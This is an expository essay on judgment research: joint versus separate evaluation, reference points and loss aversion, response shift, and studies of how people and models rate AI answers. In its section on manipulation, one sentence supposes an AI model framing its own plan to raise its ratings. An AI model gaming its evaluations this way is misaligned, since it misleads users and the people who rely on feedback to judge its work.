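The traveller's choice between plan A (four sights, no faults) and plan B (seven sights, one booking error) fits the same pattern. Simple arithmetic illustrates how the ranking can reverse, though it is not a model that Hsee fitted to data.

Give each attribute of a plan a score s, which is positive if the value is good, negative if it is bad and zero if it is neutral. Multiply the score by a weight w, for how much the traveller cares about the attribute, and by its evaluability e, from 0 (no idea whether the value is good) to 1 (a clear idea). The value of the plan is the sum over its attributes:

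V = Σ wₖeₖsₖ

Let sights have a weight of 3 and faults a weight of 2. Four sights score 1 and seven score 3. Having no booking error scores 1 and having one scores −1. The traveller needs no comparison to know that a booking error is bad, so the evaluability of faults is always 1. But a traveller who sees one plan has little idea how many sights to expect, so the evaluability of sights is only 0.2:

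V(A) = (3 × 0.2 × 1) + (2 × 1 × 1) = 2.6

V(B) = (3 × 0.2 × 3) + (2 × 1 × −1) = −0.2

Plan A does better alone. Side by side, the traveller can see that seven sights is a lot more than four, and the evaluability of sights rises to 1:

V(A) = (3 × 1 × 1) + (2 × 1 × 1) = 5

V(B) = (3 × 1 × 3) + (2 × 1 × −1) = 7

Now plan B rates higher, although the traveller cares about sights and faults as much as before. With these numbers, B's lead over A is 6e − 4, where e is the evaluability of sights, so the ranking reverses once e exceeds two-thirds. If the traveller cared twice as much about faults, the lead would be 6e − 8, and plan A would rate higher whether the plans were judged alone or together. Unequal evaluability reverses the ranking only when the hard-to-judge attribute matters enough.

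Separate ratings depend on the product of w and e, so if the number of sights barely affects them, the traveller may not care about sights or may have no idea what number to expect. An assistant needs other evidence to tell which.

Hsee got such evidence by asking people how well they could judge each attribute. In one experiment, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 and had an average of 4.9. Students who saw only one candidate offered an average salary of $26,800 if they saw the more experienced one and $32,700 if they saw the one with better grades. Students who saw both offered $33,200 and $31,200, respectively. Hsee then asked those who had seen only one candidate how clear an idea they had of how good the grades and the experience were,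 from 1 (no idea) to 4 (a clear idea). The average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience, as the explanation requires.

### Paying more for less ice cream

In all these cases, each option is better in some way. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) removed this trade-off. He asked 69 students to imagine buying ice cream on a beach. One vendor underfilled a 10-ounce cup with 8 ounces, and the other overfilled a 5-ounce cup with 7 ounces. Students who saw only one serving were willing to pay an average of $1.66 for the 8 ounces and $2.26 for the 7 ounces. Students who saw both were willing to pay an average of $1.85 for the 8 ounces and $1.56 for the 7 ounces.

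Hsee calls this a *less-is-better effect*. Few people know whether 8 ounces is a generous serving, but anyone can see whether a cup is overflowing. The effect also appeared in another experiment, in which 98 students saw life-size drawings with no measurements and the larger serving exactly filled its cup. Students who saw only one serving offered more if it was the smaller one ($2.23 against $1.80), while those who saw both offered more for the larger one ($2.02 against $1.81).

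A third experiment compared offers for two dinnerware sets. The smaller set had 24 pieces, all in good condition. The larger one had the same 24 pieces plus eight cups, two of them broken, and eight saucers, seven of them broken, so it had 31 intact pieces. When students saw the sets separately, they offered an average of $32.69 for the smaller set and $23.25 for the larger one. When they saw the sets together, they offered an average of $29.70 for the smaller set and $32.03 for the larger one.

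As Hsee points out, no student knowingly preferred less, because different students priced each option alone. Those who saw only one option may not have made a mistake, either. Hsee argues that the cup's fullness is irrelevant once the customer knows the amount of ice cream, but some people may object to paying full price to a vendor who seems stingy. And a buyer who hears that nine pieces of dinnerware are broken may reasonably worry about the other 31. That worry can't explain much of the dinnerware result, though, because students who saw the larger set beside the smaller one knew about the same broken pieces and still offered nearly $9 more for it than students who saw it alone.

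The samples were small, with an average of 23 students for each version of the first ice cream question, and the purchases were imaginary. Experience seems to weaken the effect without removing it. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018) describes inexperienced baseball card traders who would pay more for ten valuable cards than for the same ten plus three less valuable ones when they saw only one package, but more for the larger package when they saw both. Experienced traders' preferences also reversed, but less sharply. This fits the evaluability account, since experienced traders should have a better idea of what each package is worth.

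### Other explanations

The baseball card result also fits a simpler explanation, that people average the cards' values when they judge one package and add them when they compare two. Suppose a valuable card is worth 9 points and a less valuable one 3. Adding three less valuable cards to ten valuable ones lowers the average from 9 to 7.6 but raises the total from 90 to 99. This explanation also fits the dinnerware, where broken saucers lower the average value of a piece. It fits the ice cream less well, because a serving isn't made up of better and worse parts.

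Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment in which participants imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour over the proceeds from a vacant lot between their houses. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When participants compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher. Evaluability is one of several rival explanations. Unequal treatment is obviously unpleasant, but it is hard to tell whether $600 is a good share of the proceeds without the $500 to compare it with.

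Max Bazerman and colleagues proposed instead that people *want* to be treated equally but think they *should* take the larger sum. Judging one settlement alone leaves them freer to follow their feelings, while a direct comparison makes it harder to turn down an extra $100. Hsee and colleagues find this explanation appealing for conflicts between money and fairness, where they think it, evaluability or both could apply, but they doubt that it covers the other cases. It is hard to say in advance whether one "should" care more about a programmer's grades or experience, and the explanation does not account for why telling people the range of distortion figures removed the reversal for CD players.

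A related explanation concerns what people can justify. In another experiment that Hsee and colleagues describe, people overwhelmingly chose better air quality in Denver over adding a video recorder to their television, but most would pay more for the recorder when they considered the two separately. Hsee suggests that people give more weight to reasons they would find hard to defend when they are unsure what they ought to do, and they are less sure when they have nothing to compare. Hsee and colleagues add that choosing the recorder over clean air for a whole city might feel selfish, whereas people putting a price on clean air might think only of how it benefits them. If so, comparing the two adds a moral question that is absent when people judge them separately.

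Hsee also pointed to an explanation based on diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar makes less difference than the one before. Suppose a sum of money feels as large as its square root, and falling $200 behind the neighbour feels as bad as √200, or about 14. To people who judge one settlement at a time, $600 feels like √600, or 24.5, and $500 feels like √500, or 22.4, a difference of only about 2. People who compare the settlements directly may instead look at the extra $100, which feels like √100, or 10. If both groups give their own money twice the weight of the shortfall, people who judge each settlement alone rate the equal one higher (about 45 against 35), while people who compare them favour the unequal one by about 6. These figures are again only illustrative, but they show that a reversal can occur even if no attribute is hard to judge.

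This explanation might even cover the CD players, because learning the range could make one distortion figure seem good and the other bad, and the difference between good and bad feels large. But the explanation would then depend on people knowing what counts as neutral, which is much the same as evaluability. The evidence for evaluability is strongest where Hsee changed what people knew. Several explanations remain possible for fairness and public goods, where people may also be considering what they ought to prefer.

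### When the scale is the problem

Some apparent reversals may come from how people use the scale. In a 1999 study, the psychologist Michael Birnbaum asked one group how large the number 9 was on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"), and another group the same about 221. The average rating was higher for 9, though presumably nobody in either group thought that 9 was larger than 221. Birnbaum argued that 9 brings small numbers to mind and looks large among them, while 221 brings to mind other three-digit numbers and looks small.

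Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019, *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*) repeated the experiment with 444 people and got the same result, with average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But 221 was rated larger when people used a slider without numbers (3.79 against 2.61) or a scale from 1 to 1,000. More than half of those who rated 9 on the original scale answered "9", apparently because they thought they were supposed to compare it with the numbers on the scale. People rating 221 couldn't give the number itself as their answer. So the famous result comes mainly from an unusually confusing scale.

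Leong and colleagues still think Birnbaum's general warning is right, because they found the effect he described when they used other numbers. On the slider, people rated 9 as larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94), although the two are equal, and −2 as larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests one with numbers below zero.

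The warning applies to some of Hsee's results more than others. In one experiment, 83 students imagined a friend giving them either a $45 scarf from a shop where scarves cost $5 to $50, or a $55 coat from a shop where coats cost $50 to $500. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the friend's generosity at 5.63 for the scarf and 5.00 for the coat. Hsee argues that generosity should depend on what the gift cost. But "extremely generous" could mean "extremely generous for someone giving a scarf", in which case the ratings don't conflict, just as someone can call a mouse large and an elephant small.

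Differences in how people use a scale are less able to explain the price results, because $2.26 is more than $1.66 whatever people had in mind when they named a price. The ice cream and dictionary results therefore seem to show something more. A rating out of ten for a trip is more like the gift rating, and could also reflect how people use the scale.

### Rating and comparing AI answers

Developers who collect feedback on AI answers also have to decide whether annotators should rate each answer alone or choose between two. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, tested whether the two methods agree, using answers from Alpaca-7B, a small, long-outdated language model. Thirteen annotators rated single answers from 1 to 7. Another thirteen saw answers in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers turned the ratings into rankings, so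 that an answer with a 5 beat an answer with a 4, and compared these with the choices made from pairs.

The rankings from the two methods disagreed in 59.4% of 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of about 42,000 pairs judged by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. These figures include pairs in which one method gave a tie and the other a winner, which made up about 45% of the pairs judged by people. The two methods named opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs judged by people and 8.9% of those judged by the model. Among pairs where both methods named a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time for people and 38% of the time for the model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

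Some of this inconsistency is ordinary disagreement between people, since different annotators did the rating and the comparing. Annotators often disagree even when they use the same method. One annotator's choice between two answers matched the majority view of three others only 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Bansal and colleagues also found that the two answers' ratings were closer together in the inconsistent pairs. Many of these pairs were probably near ties, where noise could have changed the result even if the question had been asked the same way twice.

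GPT-3.5-Turbo did both the rating and the comparing, but its comparisons apparently often depended on the order of the answers. Bansal and colleagues showed it each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They recorded ties for 47.1% of pairs. Because they had instructed the model to choose one answer, these were apparently all cases in which the order changed its choice. In a smaller test, GPT-4's ratings and comparisons disagreed 50% of the time.

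A further test comes closer to Hsee's experiments because it used the same scale throughout. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 with both answers in view and compared them with ratings of single answers. The rankings disagreed in 58% of 500 pairs. The researchers suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers. In one example, people who compared two answers liked the one with more in it and found the other dull, while people who rated answers singly marked the fuller one down heavily for not following the instructions. This would make sense if people can easily tell whether an answer follows instructions but struggle to tell how dull it is until they see a livelier one. However, two rounds of single ratings could also disagree often, since there are so many near ties, and without knowing how often they do, we can't tell how much of the 58%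 comes from seeing two answers.

The choice of method also affected which AI system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 answers that Alpaca had written to a prompt, and human annotators judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model. When the annotators compared answers directly, ordinary Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, those chosen by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%, and those chosen by the comparisons-trained model won 45.1%. When the annotators rated answers singly, the two reward models improved on ordinary answers by about the same amount (5 and 4.3 percentage points). A developer who tested with comparisons would therefore have concluded that training on comparisons worked much better, while one who tested with ratings would have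 seen hardly any difference.

### Which verdict to trust

The ice cream and dinnerware examples support judging options side by side. A person who sees both dinnerware sets can tell that the larger one contains everything in the smaller one, and nearly everyone would want to know that before naming a price. Comparison may also help people notice substance as well as style. Hsee and colleagues mention studies in which students rated slick lecturers with little to say above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh predicted that students who compared the lectures would give more credit for content, since students who hear only one can easily tell whether the lecturer is lively but not how much the lecture has left out.

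Hsee and colleagues cite a study of real decisions in which people recalled one that had turned out very well or very badly and answered questions about how they had made it. The good and bad decisions differed most in whether people said they had considered alternatives. This is weak evidence, because people who regret a decision may be more inclined to remember not considering alternatives.

The main argument for judging an outcome alone is that people compare outcomes when they choose but usually live with them one at a time. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two pairs of loudspeakers at the same price. One pair is ugly but sounds slightly better, which a customer can hear by switching between them. A customer who buys that pair has nothing to compare it with at home, so they no longer notice the better sound but see the ugly speakers every day. Hsee and Zhang (2004) use the term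 *distinction bias* for the tendency to overestimate, while comparing, how much a difference will matter later. They suggest that someone may take a tedious job at $70,000 over an interesting one at $60,000, even though the interesting job would make them happier overall.

This argument only works for differences that people stop noticing once the alternative has gone. Living with an outcome can reveal flaws that people miss when they evaluate it separately on paper. The owner of the smaller dictionary will notice each time a word is missing, even without having seen the larger one. A slight difference in distortion, however, is hard to judge without a comparison, both in the shop and in use. Hsee's experiments measured what people would pay for imaginary goods, not how they felt after using them, so they can't show whether joint or separate judgments better predict experience.

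For the traveller, it matters what the extra sights would add to the trip. If they are three more churches at the end of a long day, comparing the plans probably makes plan B look better than it will feel. But if one of them is the place the traveller has always wanted to see, rating plan B alone could lead the traveller to overlook its main advantage because of a booking error that takes ten minutes to fix.

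People may also care about more than their own experience, as Hsee and colleagues acknowledge. In one study they review, participants who compared two candidates for Congress voted for one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanour conviction over one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When participants saw only one candidate, they rated the one with the clean record higher. The extra jobs would go to other people even if the voter never noticed them.

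Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither way of judging is reliable in general. People who judge one option can miss an important attribute because they cannot assess it, while people who compare two can give too much weight to a difference just because it is easy to see. He thinks the right method depends on the purpose, such as making consumers better off, preventing discrimination or deterring wrongdoing. A "global" evaluation would be much better in the right circumstances, presumably because people would see all the relevant options and attributes, but it is often not feasible. He makes the same case in *Deciding Inconsistently* (2023).

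Sunstein also warns that both methods are open to manipulation. As Conversable Economist quotes him, a seller whose product will appear alone should emphasize good features that buyers can judge, such as an intact cover, and describe weak features in figures that mean nothing to buyers. A seller whose product will appear beside a rival should draw attention to a difference that looks important, whether or not it affects anyone's life. An AI assistant could try to raise its ratings in the same way, by showing its plan alone when the faults are hard to see and beside a carefully chosen alternative when they are easy to see.

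Another approach is to tell people what range of values to expect. With the CD players, students' separate and joint verdicts agreed once they knew the range of distortion figures. An assistant could likewise tell the traveller how many sights other trips of the same length include, without designing a rival plan. But the choice of range affects the verdict too. Hsee and colleagues note that exam scores of 590 and 610 seem further apart if people believe scores run from 550 to 650 than if they believe the range is 400 to 800. If the assistant says that similar trips include three to eight sights, plan A will seem to include rather few, but if it says one to twenty, the traveller may see little difference between four and seven.

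## What the outcome is compared with

A traveller who hears that similar trips include three to eight sights can compare plan A's four sights with that range. A *reference point* is the level against which people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss. It can be another plan on the screen or something only the traveller knows about, such as the trip they expected or the one a friend took last year. An evaluation question can bring one of these comparisons to mind without showing any alternative.

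### The value of two hours

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built *prospect theory* on the idea that people value gains and losses, not final amounts. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of a gain or loss x as

v(x) = x^0.88 if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 if x < 0

At the reference point, x is 0. The exponent is slightly below 1, so sensitivity to both gains and losses diminishes mildly as they grow. The factor of 2.25 represents *loss aversion*, the tendency for a loss to count for more than a gain of the same size. Loss aversion is also a common explanation of why people ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

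Suppose an assistant saves someone two hours on a tax return. If they expected it to save no time, they have gained two hours, and v(2) = 2^0.88, or about 1.84. If they expected to save three hours, they are one hour short, and v(−1) = −2.25. The same two hours count as a success in the first case and a failure in the second.

The two estimates are medians from 25 graduate students, who spent three one-hour sessions choosing between gambles and sure sums of money. The typical student would risk an even chance of losing $100 only for an even chance of winning about $202. Later estimates of loss aversion are mostly lower. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average of 1.955. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024)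 lists two smaller meta-analyses, with averages of 1.31 for lotteries and 1.49 to 1.73 for choices between consumer brands. With loss aversion of 1.31, being an hour short would still count as a loss, but a smaller one than the 1.84 gained when the two hours come as a surprise. Some people aren't loss averse at all, which the averages don't show. Tversky and Kahneman studied choices about money, not satisfaction with help, so their formula can illustrate how a comparison changes a verdict but can't predict anyone's rating.

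### Five comparisons for one trip

Depending on the question, people can judge a trip plan against at least five reference points. They may think of their situation before the help when asked "Are you glad to have a plan?", and of doing the same task alone when asked "Did the assistant save you trouble?" Other questions might lead them to compare the plan with what they expected, what other people got, or the best plan available.

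We can see how much this could matter by applying the value function to sights and booking errors separately, treating one error as equivalent to two sights, and adding the results. The reference levels below are invented.

| Compared with | Reference level | Plan A (4 sights, no errors) | Plan B (7 sights, 1 error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having no plan | No sights, no errors | 3.39 | 1.40 |
| Planning the trip alone | 3 sights, 1 error | 2.84 | 3.39 |
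| What the traveller expected | 6 sights, no errors | −4.14 | −3.14 |
| A friend's trip | 4 sights, no errors | 0 | −1.51 |
| The best plan available | 8 sights, no errors | −7.62 | −6.39 |

If the traveller expected six sights and no errors, for example, plan A is two sights short, which is worth −2.25 × 2^0.88, or −4.14. Plan B has one more sight than expected, which adds 1, but its error also subtracts 4.14, for a total of −3.14.

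Both plans look good compared with no plan and bad compared with the best one available. Their ranking also changes. Compared with no plan, B's extra sights are only gains while its error is a loss, so A rates higher. If the traveller expects six sights, A's missing sights are losses too, and B rates higher. If losses counted the same as gains and every unit counted equally, B would lead by one point in every row, because its three extra sights would outweigh an error worth two. Changing the reference point would then shift both ratings equally and could never reverse their order.

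### Survival and mortality

In the best-known medical evidence, the reference point comes from the wording alone. McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many people would survive and others how many would die. Surgery had lower survival at first but higher survival after five years. Of 100 people who had surgery, 90 would survive the treatment, 68 would be alive after a year and 34 after five years. For radiation the figures were 100, 77 and 22.

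All three groups found surgery more attractive when they read about survival. *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021) reports that 75% chose surgery when they read about survival and 58% when they read about deaths. McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths seems larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. The value function is consistent with this. With an exponent of 0.88, going from 0 to 10 changes the value by 7.6, while going from 90 to 100 changes it by 5.1, before losses get any extra weight.

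Macchi and Zulato suspected a simpler cause, which was that readers might be adding up cumulative death counts. The mortality version said that 10 people would die during surgery, 32 "will have died" by one year and 66 by five years. Each number includes the previous ones, so adding them gives 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81.3% chose surgery in the survival version and only 20.0% in the mortality version. Several students remarked that the sums seemed wrong. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect too.

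They then gave another 90 students a version in which 10 would die during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five years. Surgery was chosen by 71.1% of those given the mortality wording and 73.3% of those given the survival wording. In a third study, 430 Italians read only about deaths. When the figures were cumulative, 17.0% chose surgery, compared with 68.5% when each figure added new deaths. Of those who saw the cumulative figures, 51.8% thought there was a mistake in the numbers. Many who chose radiation wrongly said that it was better in the long term.

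Misreading evidently caused most of the effect in Milan. It is less clear that it caused all of the much smaller effect in 1982. Only about 45 students read each of the clearer versions, so the data would still fit a true gap of up to roughly 20 percentage points, and the original gap was 17. But where readers take different information from the two versions, a difference between their answers is little evidence of loss aversion.

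### Expectations and satisfaction

Marketing researchers have long treated a customer's expectation as the main reference point. In the 1980 *expectation-disconfirmation model*, satisfaction depends on whether a product does better or worse than the customer expected. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews research suggesting that falling short of expectations affects satisfaction more than exceeding them, as loss aversion would suggest.

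*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 162 Americans and six language models, which ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude 4. Each person first read a page about the model they were supposedly going to use. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third, and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used their actual model to create an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

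Before the tasks, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those whose model had been undersold rated it at 4.79. Afterwards the first group's ratings had fallen and the second group's had risen, but the first group's were still higher. A high expectation seems to leave more room for disappointment but also to make people see the same performance more favourably. If people judged a model only by how far it exceeded or fell short of their expectations, the oversold group would have ended up less impressed than the undersold group.

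People who said the model had met or exceeded their expectations raised their ratings more. Answers one standard deviation higher on that question went with a change in ratings about half a standard deviation higher. The quality of the finished work had no significant relation to the change in ratings. However, someone who disliked the model for any reason might have marked it down on both questions. The quality scores were also noisy, which could have hidden a real effect of quality. They came from GPT-5, whose agreement with human raters was modest (a correlation of 0.30), though no worse than the raters' agreement with one another.

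The descriptions also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, people in the oversold group sent more and shorter messages, and their submissions were closer to the model's wording. So the groups may have differed in their experience of using the model as well as in what they compared it with. But the descriptions had no detectable effect on the quality of the work, which did improve with stronger models.

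Morabito and colleagues conclude that users' ratings reflect expectations at least as much as they reflect the model, and extend this to public leaderboards. The claim about leaderboards goes further than their evidence, since the best-known one hides the models' names until people have voted. Other studies have found weaker effects. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) reports that people expected to do better with an ordinary computer mouse when it was labelled AI-assisted, but the label affected neither their performance nor their ratings afterwards. The results may differ because it is easier to judge how well a mouse works than how good an acronym is. In *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of searches with a chatbot, overall satisfaction correlated only weakly with the share of prompts where the chatbot exceeded expectations (0.17) and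 the share where it fell short (−0.14).

People also compare an outcome with what nearly happened. In 1995 the psychologists Victoria Medvec, Scott Madey and Thomas Gilovich showed students footage of medallists at the 1992 Summer Olympics and asked them to rate the athletes' expressions from 1 (agony) to 10 (ecstasy). When the athletes learned how they had placed, silver medallists averaged 4.8 and bronze medallists 7.1. On the podium, the averages were 4.3 and 5.7. The researchers suggested that silver medallists were thinking of the gold they had just missed, and bronze medallists of how close they had come to winning no medal.

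In 2005 Peter McGraw, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock argued that the athletes' expectations mattered more than the first study had allowed. In 2021 William Hedgcock and colleagues used software to analyse photographs of 413 medallists. Bronze medallists again looked happier than silver medallists, and the results gave some support to both explanations. The athletes' faces showed how they felt shortly after the result, and a silver medallist who looked miserable might still have preferred silver to bronze.

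### Better models and harsher votes

Expectations can also rise because other products improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu, who also did the PRISM analysis of priorities and ratings, looked for this in votes from Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

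For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start.

Chen and colleagues describe this with a threshold. If q₁ and q₂ are the quality of the two answers as the voter sees it, and t is the lowest quality the voter will accept, the vote is "both are bad" when

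max(q₁, q₂) < t

A rise in t makes voters reject both answers more often but doesn't change which answer is better. Closer scrutiny would also make voters reject both more often, because they would notice more flaws and judge the same answers to be worse.

Newer users apparently arrived with higher standards. With each later month of arrival, users' first vote on a given pair was 1.25 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad". Existing users also became harsher. Among voters seen over at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people sharing a connection.

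People may also have begun to ask harder questions. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, and for the length of the conversation, lowered the monthly rise only from 1.71 to 1.57 points, and the rise was still 1.30 points for easy prompts in English. But the data do not include the prompts themselves, so people could have become more demanding in ways the difficulty labels missed. Chen and colleagues also removed nearly all of the trend from one model's results by subtracting the trend in other models' results. This helps correct ratings but doesn't establish the cause, because harder prompts would probably also affect all the models.

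If voters' standards did rise, they seem to have risen gradually, because seeing a strong model in one round did not make people harsher in the next. This looks different from the effect of putting two plans side by side, which is immediate.

Over the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed between May 2023 (19.4%) and August 2024 (20.6%), so it did not reflect how much the models had improved. A typical model from the end of the period would have beaten a typical one from the start about 78% of the time.

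### When the scale itself moves

A voter who rejects an answer in 2024 may like it less than they would have in 2023, or they may like it just as much but use "bad" for more things. Health researchers face the same uncertainty when they ask patients about their quality of life, and they call a change in patients' standards *response shift*. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (Fabian, 2021) describes a man who was asked early in chemotherapy whether his illness limited his hobbies. He answered "quite a bit" and said that gardening had become very difficult. Four weeks later he could no longer garden at all and was reading instead, but he answered "a little". He may have discovered that he enjoyed reading, or he may have stopped counting the loss of his garden as a limitation.

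Researchers use a *then-test* to separate a change in a patient's condition from a change in the standard the patient uses to rate it. After treatment, they ask patients to rate their present condition and then to rate again how they were before treatment. Suppose a patient gives a 6 both before and after treatment, but now rates the earlier condition as a 4. If the patient used the same standard for both of the later ratings, their condition has improved by two points, and the original 6 came from a more generous standard.

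But faulty memory produces the same numbers. In a 1989 study that Fabian describes, students took a study-skills course that did not improve their skills by any objective measure. Students who rated themselves 6 at the start and 6 at the end tended to remember having started at 4, apparently because they assumed the course must have helped. A then-test would have counted this as a two-point improvement. Patients who endured a difficult treatment have an even stronger reason to believe it was worth it. A meta-analysis of 19 studies found response shifts in both directions, generally small, but most of this research relies on the then-test.

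Fabian argues that the same problem affects surveys of life satisfaction. He calls it *scale norming* when the points on a person's scale change meaning but the person's satisfaction stays the same. This differs from adaptation, as when someone actually stops minding a scar, and from cases in which adopting a new standard makes people feel better, as when someone in lockdown reflects on how lucky they are to be healthy. In all three cases the person may give a higher number than before, and researchers can't tell from the number alone which has occurred.

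Scale norming can also hide an improvement. Someone who rates their life at 8 and expects it to get better may want to save the 10 for later. As their life improves, they keep answering 8 but mean something better by it each time. Fabian's main example is Tongans who moved to New Zealand after winning a visa lottery. Their incomes rose, but they placed themselves no higher than unsuccessful applicants on a ten-step ladder from the poorest to the rich. They did place themselves 0.75 of a step above where they remembered being in Tonga. They weren't told whose wealth the ladder covered, so they may have compared themselves with Tongans before the move and with New Zealanders after it.

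To address the objection about memory, Fabian surveyed 278 master's students and 1,050 Australians. He asked them to draw a line showing their life satisfaction over the past ten years, to rate their satisfaction now, and to say how they would have rated it ten years ago. He reasoned that a false memory should affect both the line and the rating for ten years ago, so it could not explain a difference between them. In 13.6% of cases, the answers suggested scale norming. Some people drew a large rise or fall but gave the same or nearly the same rating for both dates, while others gave ratings that changed in the opposite direction to their line.

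This argument works against a consistent false memory, but not against random error. Someone who is vague about the past may remember it one way while drawing and another way when choosing a number. This is more likely among the Australians, who answered 57 other questions in the same survey. But the students answered the three questions in a row and could check their answers, and inconsistencies were slightly more common among them. Fabian accepts that careless answers or very wide gaps between the points on people's scales could produce similar results, and that he has not proved that scale norming occurs. Even if every apparent case is real, most people's answers showed no sign of scale norming. But if it tends to affect the people whose lives have changed the most, it could still distort estimates of what helped them.

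An assistant could therefore get an 8 from the same person every month for a year while its help steadily improves. Asking "is this better than last year?" would avoid the moving scale but depend on the person's memory. The Arena results suggest another check, in which the person rates an old answer again alongside new ones. If their rating of the old answer has dropped, their standard has probably changed, although this would not show whether they now enjoy such answers less or only describe them differently.

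### Is disappointment a mistake?

Some economists regard reference dependence as an error. Two hours are two hours, on this view, and someone who is unhappy with them because they hoped for three has misjudged what they received. Others reply that the disappointment is real and is part of how things went for that person. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, include both positions in one formula, which in simplified form is

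welfare = value of the outcome + π × value of the comparison

where π is 0 if the comparison is an error and 1 if it belongs to the person's welfare. Suppose each hour saved is worth 1, and each hour short of expectations costs a further 1.25, so that an hour below the reference point matters 2.25 times as much as one above it. Saving two hours when the person expected three is then worth 2 if the disappointment is an error, and 2 − 1.25 = 0.75 if it isn't. The help was worthwhile in both cases. The value function alone gave −2.25 because it counts only the comparison and leaves out the two hours.

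The charge of error is most convincing for the cancer treatments. The same number of patients live and die in both versions, and the wording does not affect a patient's life after surgery. If the wording alone changes the choice, at least one of the two choices is hard to defend. An expectation differs from wording because the person had it before anyone asked. Someone who was counting on three free hours may have promised to be somewhere in the third. Even if they had made no plans, they feel let down whether or not they fill in a survey. But a traveller who was happy until the assistant asked whether this was the best plan available may be disappointed only because of the question.

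Real disappointment can still get too much weight. It may pass in ten minutes, while the person keeps the two hours, and a rating taken in those ten minutes can't show how long the feeling will last. Some comparisons are also informative. An Arena voter who rejects an answer that would have impressed them a year earlier may know that better answers are now easy to get. That is a good reason to switch models, but the answer is still as useful as it was.

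Reck and Seibold show that some policy decisions do not depend on whether the losses people feel are real or an error. In their simplest model, where people are averse to losses of one good, lowering the reference point improves welfare in both cases, because it either reduces real losses or stops people making bad choices to avoid mistaken ones. In Germany, many workers retire exactly at the official "normal" age, apparently because they see retiring later as a loss of leisure. Raising that age lowers their reference point for leisure, so in this model it makes them better off. Taken literally, this would mean setting the age as high as possible. But Reck and Seibold point out that the benefit can disappear if people also have a reference point for income, and in the published version (Reck and Seibold 2026) they claim gains only for "local" increases.

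The result applies only partly to help that someone has already received, because there is no longer a choice to improve. If disappointment is an error, promising less would have improved the person's report without doing them any more good. If disappointment counts, promising less would have spared them some of it. But promising less may not improve the report. In Morabito and colleagues' experiment, people whose model had been undersold still thought less of it at the end than people whose model had been oversold.

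## Asking what people would pay or what they would accept

Economists often ask people to value an outcome in money, because people can change what they mean by 8 out of 10, while ten dollars buys the same things whatever someone expected beforehand. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something, and *willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least they would take to go without it. The two amounts can differ by a factor of two or three for the same coffee mug, and by much more for a website.

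### What standard theory predicts

Each measure is the payment that leaves a person exactly as well off as before. Let u(m, 1) be someone's utility when they have an income of m and the good, and u(m, 0) their utility when they have the same income without it. Then

u(m − WTP, 1) = u(m, 0)

u(m + WTA, 0) = u(m, 1)

In the first equation the person starts without the good and buys it. In the second they start with it and sell it.

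Suppose the good is a month's use of an AI assistant, and utility is ln(income), plus 0.02 for anyone who has the assistant. For someone with an income of $3,000 a month,

WTP = 3,000 × (1 − e^−0.02) ≈ $59.40

WTA = 3,000 × (e^0.02 − 1) ≈ $60.60

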